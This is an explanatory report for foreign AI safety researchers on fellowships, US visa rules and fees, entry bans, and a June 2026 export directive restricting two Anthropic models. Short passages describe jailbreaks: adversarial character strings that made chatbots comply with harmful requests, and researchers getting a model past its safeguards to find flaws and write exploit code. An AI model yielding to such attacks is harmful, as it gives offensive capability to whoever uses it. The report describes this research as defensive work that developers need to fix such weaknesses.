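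California adds a penalty of $5,000 to $15,000 for each wilful violation, and up to $25,000 if the employer makes a practice of it. The penalty does not apply to honest mistakes. For a cohort of 50 fellows, the maximum would be $1.25 million if the state counted one violation per fellow. In Britain, a fellow with worker status who was paid £2,310 a week for four months could claim about £4,200 in holiday pay, and the tax authority could separately pursue the host for unpaid tax and national insurance.

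Anthropic could absorb these sums, but they might force a small nonprofit to close. A nonprofit therefore has more reason to hire a lawyer or a payroll company before the fellowship starts, with money it could have spent on another fellow.

### What fellows do afterwards

In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had received full-time offers. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the share receiving offers at 25 to 50 percent and links the 80 percent figure to the first cohort. If that cohort had 15 people, 80 percent would be only 12 of them.

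Anthropic's latest figures, which cover a larger programme, report that over 65 percent of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35 percent of those from past cohorts have joined the company. Results have not necessarily worsened, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it or turn down a job offer, and recent fellows have had less time to publish or join.

As with MATS, selection makes it hard to know how much of this the programme caused. Anthropic also chooses both the fellows and the employees, so the hiring figure partly reflects how many people it wants to hire. Still, applicants without work authorisation miss what is in effect a four-month trial for a job, and more than a third of those who complete it are hired. Anthropic would make "every reasonable effort" to get a visa for a foreign researcher it hired directly, but that researcher would have to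 impress the company without that trial.

### The OpenAI and Astra fellowships

Other AI safety fellowships are more open to people without US work authorisation. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship that provides a stipend and mentors from the company. Fellows can work remotely or from the Berkeley offices of Constellation, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research. They get credits to use OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial result, such as a paper or dataset.

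Scholars World, a scholarship listings site, gives more detail, apparently from the application form. It mentions support for J-1 visas and for foreign students who can work under their student visas. It is a weak source, but its description matches OpenAI's announcement where the two overlap.

Constellation also runs its own programme. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, fellows spend five months in Berkeley and receive $8,400 a month. The programme offers "support and guidance" with visas, though Constellation does not name the visa or promise to arrange one. Constellation reports that over 80 percent of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but this figure has the same selection problem.

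| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Nearly five months | Five months |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week in 2026 | $3,850 a week, according to Scholars World | $8,400 a month, or about $1,940 a week |
| Place of work | US, UK or Canada; remote work possible within them | Berkeley or remote | Berkeley only |
| Visa help | None | J-1 and student visas, according to Scholars World | Support and guidance |

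Marina could apply to OpenAI and ask to work from Brazil, though OpenAI's announcement does not specify which countries it allows. Astra would be a better choice if she wanted to be in Berkeley, but she would have little time to get a visa. For the January 2026 cohort, Constellation sent acceptances on 6 November for a start on 5 January, 60 days later.

### Why a nonprofit may succeed where a company does not

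Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, though it has the money to do so. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* position pays philosophers, economists and other experts between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months and gives them access to internal tools, but applicants must already have US work authorisation.

Making fellows employees might solve the problem in Britain, but it would not in the United States. A company can normally enter the H-1B lottery only once a year, in the spring, and successful candidates start in October at the earliest, which is of little use for a four-month fellowship starting in January. The J-1 has no lottery and does not require a job. A nonprofit that runs mentored research in one building can show a J-1 sponsor where the researcher will work and who will supervise them. Some research nonprofits are sponsors themselves, including Carnegie Science, which runs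 a *J-1 Visa* programme.

Companies can host J-1 researchers too, and OpenAI's fellowship apparently offers the visa. Constellation ran the applications for Anthropic's 2026 cohorts and the Berkeley workspace that hosted them, so Anthropic had a partner with experience of foreign fellows. Its refusal to offer the visa therefore looks more like a choice than a legal barrier. One possible reason is that J-1 hosts have to supervise their researchers, and closer supervision would make the fellows look more like employees. Anthropic may also have enough good applicants who don't need visas.

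A nonprofit can also host people without paying them. Under Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, people who already work full-time on AI safety come to Berkeley for three to six months and continue their own projects. Constellation covers housing, travel and meals but pays no stipend. This arrangement is close to what the B-1 visa allows, so a researcher with a salary from a Brazilian university might be able to come as a business visitor. Marina has no such salary. Constellation sometimes finds funding for visiting fellows, but if it did so for her, she might need a different visa.

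## US work visas: the $100,000 H-1B fee and refusals of qualified researchers

A fellowship can lead to a permanent job in the United States, but a foreign researcher usually needs an H-1B visa to take it. In September 2025, the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for H-1B workers from abroad, which applied to both companies and research nonprofits. Courts have since blocked it, and the government has proposed a similar fee that research nonprofits would not pay. Some researchers qualify for a visa but cannot get one because of their nationality or past work, or for reasons they never learn.

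### The lottery and who can avoid it

The H-1B is for jobs that usually require at least a bachelor's degree. Of the 85,000 new visas available each year, 20,000 are for people with a master's degree or higher from a US institution (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*). Employers enter their candidates in a lottery in March and can file petitions for those selected from April.

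According to Particle.news' *Appeals Court Speeds Challenge to $100,000 H‑1B Fee* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began weighting the H-1B lottery by wage on 27 February 2026. Candidates at the highest of four official wage levels for their occupation and area get four entries, and those at the lowest get one. This hurts junior researchers and the small companies that might hire them.

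*Policy primer* (Milliken, 2025) lists university-affiliated nonprofits and nonprofit research organisations among the employers exempt from the H-1B cap. An AI safety nonprofit without a university affiliation would have to qualify as a nonprofit research organisation. Federal regulation requires that the IRS recognise such an organisation as tax-exempt, as it does any 501(c)(3), and that research be a "fundamental activity" of the organisation.

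The regulation defines research broadly. Basic research seeks knowledge without a specific application in mind, or at least without an immediate commercial goal. Applied research seeks ways to meet a specific, recognised need. Both can be in the sciences, social sciences or humanities, so a nonprofit can qualify whether it studies AI governance or runs experiments on models.

Until January 2025, the organisation had to be "primarily engaged" in research. The newer wording helps nonprofits that do several things. One that splits its time between research and training newcomers might have failed the old test but now has a good case. One that only makes grants or lobbies would probably fail both tests. A nonprofit has to prove its status when it petitions, for example with its founding documents, publications and research budget. The test may change again, because in 2025 DHS put a revision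 of the exemption on its list of planned rules.

Whether an employer must enter the H-1B lottery depends on its legal form, not on the value of the research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so it has to enter the lottery even for a safety researcher. A nonprofit in Berkeley that runs the same experiments is exempt and can file in any month.

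The exemption applies to the job, so if a researcher leaves the nonprofit for a company, the company generally has to enter the lottery, unless the researcher already has an H-1B that counted towards the limit. A company's employee can still be exempt if they spend at least half their working time at a qualifying nonprofit or university, on work that supports its research or mission. Someone with an exempt job can also take a second H-1B job at a company without going through the lottery, as long as they keep the first.

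### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employers paid $100,000. His stated reason was that some employers had abused the program to replace Americans and lower wages. The Secretary of Homeland Security could make exceptions in the national interest for particular people, companies or industries.

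Nonprofits got no general exception to the fee. Milliken pointed out that none of the agencies' explanations exempted employers outside the annual limit on H-1B visas. A small safety nonprofit outside the limit could still file at any time of year, but it owed the same $100,000 fee as Google.

A month later, the administration exempted employers from the fee for people who were already in the United States and changed their status there, such as students moving to an H-1B. An employer could therefore hire a Brazilian finishing a degree at Berkeley without paying the fee, but would owe $100,000 to hire one living in São Paulo.

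Federal judges have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. According to the employment law firm Littler, one district court ruled that it fell within the president's power over entry. The challengers appealed to the D.C. Circuit. *DC Circ. Skeptical That Review Of $100K H-1B Fee Is Foreclosed* (Eakin, 2026) reported that two of the judges at the March hearing seemed uneasy with the government's argument that courts could not review the fee. The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

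Twenty states brought a separate case in Massachusetts, arguing that the fee made it harder to staff public universities, schools and hospitals. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for the states and cancelled the policies that put the fee into effect. He found that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Sorokin put his ruling on hold while the government asked an appeals court to keep the fee in force.

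On 24 July, in *California v. Mullin* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit refused that request. The government had relied on a law that lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners or impose "any restrictions he may deem to be appropriate". It argued that a required payment was one such restriction.

The court replied that Congress must speak clearly before the executive can charge people for costs that do not directly benefit them. Elsewhere in immigration law, Congress names the fees and specifies how agencies should use the money. Neither provision behind the proclamation mentions a payment like this one, and the government did not dispute that this was the first time a president had used them to impose one. The Supreme Court had also recently held in a tariff case that a power to "regulate" did not include a power to tax. The First Circuit saw no reason in the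 government's argument to read "restriction" more broadly than "regulate".

The First Circuit decided only that the government had not shown it was likely to win, so the appeal continues. Employers now have a second ruling that protects them. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*, a federal judge in California has since also cancelled the policies behind the fee, because the agencies had not followed the required procedures for making rules.

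The proclamation was due to expire in September 2026, but Trump extended it to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The extension does not undo the court rulings, and *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes the renewed fee as blocked. As of early December, the proclamation still exists, but the government apparently cannot collect the fee. That could change quickly if the government wins an appeal or if the Supreme Court restores the fee while an appeal is pending.

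### The proposed $103,265 fee

In August, the government tried a different fee. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS)'s *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. Universities and research nonprofits would not pay it. DHS says the new fee rests on a different legal authority from the old one.

The proposal covers fewer employers but more workers than the old fee. It has no exception for people already in the United States, so a company would have to pay the fee to hire a foreign student who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford. Under the October 2025 guidance, it could have hired that student without paying the $100,000.

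A spokesperson for US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides petitions, said that the fee would recover costs that taxpayers otherwise pay. DHS expects it to raise $8.8 billion a year, assuming that employers still use all 85,000 places. That assumption is doubtful because applications fell sharply after the first fee, according to Anderson (cited by McKenzie), and DHS itself predicts that the new fee will reduce them.

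The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the proposal is illegal. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), the institute's main objection is that the law lets USCIS recover the cost of processing immigration and citizenship applications, but this fee would pay for much broader work by several departments. A different objection succeeded against the first fee. This time DHS has a statute that mentions fees, so the dispute would be about how much that statute allows.

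The Institute also warns that employers might not fill all the places. That would be bad for most employers but could help the richest AI companies. If fewer than 85,000 candidates applied, there would be no lottery, and a company willing to pay $103,265 could be confident of getting a place for the researcher it wanted. A startup that could not pay would lose the chance it now has in the lottery.

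Paying would still be risky for some companies. Bo Cooper, an immigration lawyer, told McKenzie that the proposal would not refund the fee if DHS rejects the petition, and that a worker could change employers after the company paid. Public comments closed on 24 September. In early December, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project still listed the rule as proposed, so employers do not have to pay the fee yet.

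### What it would cost to hire Marina

Suppose two employers in Berkeley, each with 20 staff, want to hire Marina from São Paulo. One is a nonprofit research organisation, and the other is a startup that sells safety tests to AI companies. The figures below use the fees USCIS adopted in April 2024 and the $215 registration fee it introduced for the 2025 lottery. They exclude lawyers' fees and the cost of the visa application itself.

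| | Nonprofit | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery registration | None | $215 |
| Petition | $460 | $460 |
| Asylum Program Fee | None | $300 |
| Fee for training US workers | None | $750 |
| Anti-fraud fee | $500 | $500 |
| **Total with no extra fee** | **$960** | **$2,225** |
| **Total with the $100,000 fee** | **$100,960** | **$102,225** |
| **Total with the proposed fee** | **$960** | **$105,490** |

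No extra fee applies in early December, so both employers can afford the petition, and the main difference is time. The nonprofit could file this month and pay just under $3,000 more for a decision within 15 business days. Marina would then need a visa interview, but she could plausibly start work in the spring. The startup would have to register her in March and win the lottery, in which she might have only one entry because she is early in her career. She could not start there until October 2027.

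Under the old $100,000 fee, the nonprofit would lose most of its advantage. It could still hire Marina sooner, but the fee might equal most of a junior researcher's annual salary. The nonprofit would have a strong reason to choose an equally good candidate already in the country, or to pay Marina to work from Brazil.

Under the proposed fee, the startup would pay about 110 times as much as the nonprofit for the same person. It would owe the $103,265 only when it filed the petition, so losing the lottery would cost it $215. An H-1B usually lasts up to three years and can be extended to six. If Marina stayed for all six, the fee would come to about $17,200 a year, but if she left after one, the startup would have paid the full amount for one year's work.

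The two fees could also apply together. DHS proposed charging the new fee on top of any other payments. If it became final and a higher court restored the old fee, the startup would owe $205,490 and the nonprofit would owe $100,960.

If the nonprofit failed the research test, it would have to enter the lottery and would owe the proposed fee despite being a charity. A safety organisation that expects to hire from abroad has reason to consider that test when it chooses its legal form and describes its work to the IRS. But a nonprofit cannot sell shares to investors or give researchers stock, so few founders would choose charitable status for the visas alone.

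### The O-1 visa and the case of Zifan Wang

An employer that loses the lottery may still be able to use the O-1, which has no annual limit and is exempt from both six-figure fees. At 2024 rates, the petition would cost the nonprofit $530 and the startup $830.

The difficult part is proving extraordinary ability. Without a major international award, the employer needs at least three of eight kinds of evidence:

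- lesser national or international prizes
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- articles about the researcher in professional or major media
- judging other people's work
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- an essential role at a distinguished organisation
- a high salary

USCIS then considers the record as a whole, so meeting three of these does not guarantee approval. Marina might have a few papers and have reviewed conference submissions, which would count as judging. She would still need a third kind of evidence, and a master's graduate is unlikely to have made a contribution of major significance. The O-1 also tends to favour fields where papers and citations come quickly over fields where a researcher might work on one hard problem for years.

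A researcher who passes this test may still be unable to enter the United States. USCIS approves the petition, but the State Department decides separately whether to issue the visa stamp that a traveller needs at the border. Someone whose stamp has expired can often keep working in the country but generally needs a new one to return from a trip abroad, so travelling for a holiday or a conference can put their job at risk.

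In January 2026, the State Department refused the safety researcher Zifan Wang a new O-1 visa stamp, and he then moved to London. Wang had co-authored a well-known 2023 paper showing that strings of seemingly meaningless characters could make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Attacks developed on openly available models also worked on commercial ones. Developers need to know about such weaknesses to fix them.

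The reason for the refusal is unclear. Consular officers can refuse someone with an approved petition because of a security concern, doubts about the application or missing documents. Some refusals are provisional, and the officer can reverse them after further checks. One case does not show how often this happens to safety researchers, but it shows that a strong record and an existing career do not secure a researcher's place in the country.

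Someone in Wang's position has little chance of overturning a refusal in court. US courts generally do not review decisions on individual visas. Even when a refusal affects an American's constitutional rights, judges usually ask only whether the government gave a legitimate reason in good faith. The practical solution is often for the employer to let the researcher work from another country where it has an office or can arrange payroll.

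### Entry bans by nationality

The US bars some researchers from entry because of their nationality, whatever their qualifications. In June 2025, Trump signed a proclamation that fully barred citizens of 12 countries, including Iran, Afghanistan and Sudan, and partly barred citizens of seven others. A second proclamation in December expanded the list to 39 countries, effective 1 January 2026. The administration's reasons included poor vetting information from some governments and high numbers of visa overstays.

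A full ban generally stops immigrants and temporary visitors on any visa. A partial ban typically covers immigrants, business visitors, tourists, students and J-1 exchange visitors, but not H-1B or O-1 workers. A Nigerian researcher who cannot come to MATS on a J-1 can therefore still apply for an H-1B to work at a nonprofit in Berkeley, while an Iranian with the same record could not use either visa.

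Partial bans are hardest on people at the start of their careers, because most fellowships in Berkeley depend on the visas that the bans suspend. Researchers can still come only if an employer will hire them for a skilled job without a prior fellowship, or if they have already achieved enough to qualify for an O-1 visa.

The bans do not apply to US permanent residents or to dual nationals who travel on the passport of a country that is not on the list, so a Nigerian who is also a British citizen can use a British passport. Athletes travelling to the World Cup, the Olympics and other major sporting events are also exempt. Scientists have no equivalent exemption, though officials can admit individuals in the national interest.

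A court challenge to the bans would be difficult. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier ban on several nationalities because it was neutral on its face and the government had based it on a worldwide review of security information.

### The policy on online "censorship"

Another State Department policy concerns what applicants have worked on. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in," censoring Americans. The internal memo behind the policy gave examples of government actions, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or fining the platforms. The department first used the policy in July, against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues and family members.

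The policy became much broader in December. According to press reports, a State Department cable told consular officers to search H-1B applicants' work histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety (dealing with abuse on online services). If officers found any, they were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The government acknowledged the cable but never released it.

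Later that month, Rubio took action against five people, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and the heads of organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States. Rubio declared him deportable, but a court temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a nonprofit whose roughly 500 members in 47 countries study how technology affects society, sued in March 2026. In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July while the case continues.

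The Coalition argued that the policy violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a public debate, since foreigners could lose their visas for calling for more content moderation but not for calling for less. It also argued that the policy was too vague and that the government was using visa threats to coerce researchers. It cited members who had refused to put their names on a report, stopped travelling or asked the Coalition to take them off its website. The Coalition stopped holding events in the United States and split its annual summit in two, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, so that members would not have to cross a border.

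The government denied that there was a single policy. It said there was a narrow rule about visas and a separate, individual decision to deport Ahmed. It also said the Coalition's losses came from its members' own choices, and that foreigners could raise objections in their own deportation cases. On the main question, it argued that the policy dealt with conduct rather than speech, and that courts should defer to the government on immigration and foreign affairs. Its lawyer told the court that someone with no link to a foreign government who merely advocated content moderation had "nothing to fear from this policy".

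The government did not follow that assurance, which would otherwise have been a good answer. Judge James Boasberg found that the government had not linked any of the private researchers and nonprofit leaders it targeted to the use of a foreign government's power. When he asked about them, the government's lawyer said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases. Yet the department had publicly presented the same cases as examples of the policy at work and warned that it might add more names.

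Boasberg accepted that the United States has a legitimate interest in stopping foreign officials from suppressing Americans' speech. But the policy also covered a large amount of ordinary research and advocacy, and it selected people for their views. Boasberg found the First Amendment claim likely to succeed on those grounds, so he did not decide the arguments about vagueness and coercion.

The suspension applies to the whole policy, not only to the Coalition's members. But it is temporary, and it did not reverse any individual refusal or give anyone a visa. It is unclear whether the government has appealed.

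### Whether the policy reaches AI safety work

The court's opinion does not concern AI safety researchers. The people the government targeted worked on social media and other online platforms, and the Coalition's evidence came from that field. No AI safety researcher is confirmed to have lost a visa under the policy. Wang's refusal came the month after the cable, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected, and the cable reportedly set criteria for the H-1B rather than the O-1.

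Some AI safety work fits the cable's wording. AI companies also have trust and safety teams, which stop people from using models for fraud, harassment or child abuse images. An H-1B applicant who had worked on one of those teams, built a filter for a chatbot's harmful answers, or studied whether models spread political misinformation could have matched the description. A consular officer would have had much less reason to question a mathematician working on AI theory or an interpretability researcher.

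Governance researchers might face a different risk if they have worked for a foreign regulator. The government cited a letter that Breton sent to the platform X while he was a European commissioner, which warned of penalties under European law. Boasberg treated Breton's case as closer than the private researchers' cases because Breton had held public office. Someone who helped the European Union enforce its AI rules against American companies might be in a similar position, although the original memo was about speech and most AI safety rules are not.

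While the suspension lasts, consular officers should not apply the policy, but an applicant may find it hard to tell whether an officer has done so, because officers can still ask about past jobs and often give little explanation for refusals. Leaving trust and safety work off a CV would be a serious mistake, because lying about something important on a visa application can lead to a permanent ban. Describing the work accurately and concretely is safer, for example as "testing whether a model gives instructions for making weapons".

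## The June 2026 export directive to Anthropic

A researcher with a visa and a job can still lose access to the technology the job depends on. In June 2026, the US government used export law to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The ban lasted 18 days, and officials have since said that they could use the same power again.

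### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing security flaws in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

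At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

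The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

On 26 June, Lutnick eased the directive in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, to "their foreign national employees" and to Anthropic's own foreign national employees, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. The exemption may not have covered foreign fellows, because Anthropic does not officially employ the people in its fellowship.

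Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

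During the ban, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that this was an attempt to comply with the order. If Anthropic can now identify foreign users, it could comply with another order by cutting off only them. That would spare American customers, but it would also reduce the pressure on the government to lift that ban quickly.

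### When showing someone technology counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of most US goods, software and "technology" with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

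Under the deemed export rule, showing Marina controlled technology or source code in Berkeley counts as an export to Brazil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule uses a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Marina would still be a foreign person on an H-1B work visa, but not with a green card. Employers have to consider this before the researcher arrives, because an H-1B or O-1 petition requires them to certify whether they need an export licence to share their technology with that person.

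Most deemed exports do not need a licence. Whether one does usually depends on whether the technology is on BIS's control list and which country the person comes from. But BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. Lutnick's letter was one of these "is informed" letters, which take effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

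Two exclusions from the EAR protect most academic work. The first covers technology and software that are already published, such as a journal paper or a model that anyone can download. The second covers the results of "fundamental research", which is research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend to publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information or for inventions it wants to patent, but the second exclusion no longer applies if the sponsor can block publication for other reasons.

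The fundamental research exclusion covers what researchers produce, but not everything they use. If Marina's mentor shows her a company's controlled source code to help with their project, that release is not permitted just because they plan to publish.

Most fellowship projects fit the exclusion well, since they aim to produce a public paper. The exclusion is less useful to someone testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because the host may reasonably keep the results secret, and research does not qualify if the researchers have agreed to keep it secret.

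### The legal grounds for the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers cited in Lutnick's letter. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

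The military intelligence rule poorly fits an order that covered every nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic would have needed a licence because Chinese or Russian spies might misuse the model. Mayer Brown accepted that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but found no precedent for applying the rule to foreigners of every nationality.

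The emerging technology power has its own procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that they said the Act requires (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered part of their question at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

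### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and users send prompts and get replies without ever receiving the model's weights or source code. BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as a service. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it took the view that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website at the end of June.

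Congress also seems to have thought BIS lacked this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the House passed the bill because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software.

The government could argue that using a model is a way of acquiring it through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that giving a foreign person in the United States a compiled program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can use it to reconstruct some of the source code. The essay argues that a chatbot's reply likewise should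 not count as a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation.

Rozenshtein also raises the theory that some of the answers are controlled technology. An answer with the details someone needs to build a controlled cyberweapon might qualify, and the user has certainly received it. But Lutnick's order named the models rather than any category of answers, and most of what Fable 5 writes contains no such details. The government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers.

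The order was therefore legally weak as applied to ordinary users, but stronger as applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Weights are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, direct access to them is probably a release. A court could have restored customers' access to the models and still left a foreign interpretability researcher at Anthropic unable to work with the weights.

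No court decided the question while the ban lasted. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer use the models. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which a related law protects from some controls. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

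### The abandoned rule on model weights

The government had tried to control AI models once before, in a more conventional way. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced models to the export control list. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted those whose weights anyone can download.

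That rule would have affected far fewer people than the June order. It covered only transfers of model weights, so it would not have applied to people who used a model over the internet. The rule was also public and applied the same threshold to every developer, so a company could work out in advance whether it needed a licence.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. In June 2026, the same administration imposed a broader restriction on one company, Anthropic.

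| What a foreign researcher uses | Usual position before June 2026 | Under the 12 June order |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and downloadable models | No licence | No licence |
| A closed model, over the internet | No licence | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| The weights of a closed model | Possibly an export, but the weights had no entry of their own on the control list | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
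| A model's answer containing controlled weapons information | Possibly a licence | Possibly a licence, whichever model wrote it |

### The security case and the reply

The government had reason to worry about these models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a serious jailbreak could have given those abilities to anyone with an account.

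David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated such a jailbreak. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Another official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

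Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the ban. They argued that the ban made finding and fixing flaws harder for defenders, and that foreigners could still use Kimi freely.

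Anthropic ran the tests itself and stood to benefit from this result. But the comparison directly addresses the government's claim, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order followed the government's assessment of the risk, but did not describe its findings. On the public evidence, Anthropic's case about this jailbreak is stronger than the government's. The government could still be right that a worse one was likely, since Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

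Even then, nationality is a poor way to decide who may use the model. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a foreign employee whom Anthropic had already vetted might be helping to fix the flaw it exploits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as numbered shipments of chips. The best defence of the government's choice is that it had few other options. Just Security's analysis of the order notes that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may be able to act only through private letters to individual companies.

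### What a lab does to comply

A company that wants to keep foreign researchers on sensitive work usually writes a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists what BIS looks for in one:

- commitment from management
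- physical security
- information security
- screening of staff
- training
- regular self-evaluation

AI companies have to adapt the information security part because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored anywhere, for example when an employee asks an unreleased model about weapons. A chip maker can keep its controlled designs in a locked folder and record who opens it, but that method doesn't cover information a model generates. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

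It also recommends stricter vetting for more sensitive access. If a safety researcher used only released models, the AI company would check their immigration status and look for their name on sanctions and similar lists. If the researcher queried unreleased models or ran tests for hacking or weapons abilities, the company would also review their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. If they could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards, it would add a long questionnaire and continuous checks, adapted from those the government uses for security clearances.

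Many safety researchers would face the strictest checks, because interpretability researchers often need the weights and people who test for dangerous abilities often need a version of the model without its safeguards. A foreign engineer who works on the company's website would face much less scrutiny than a foreign safety researcher.

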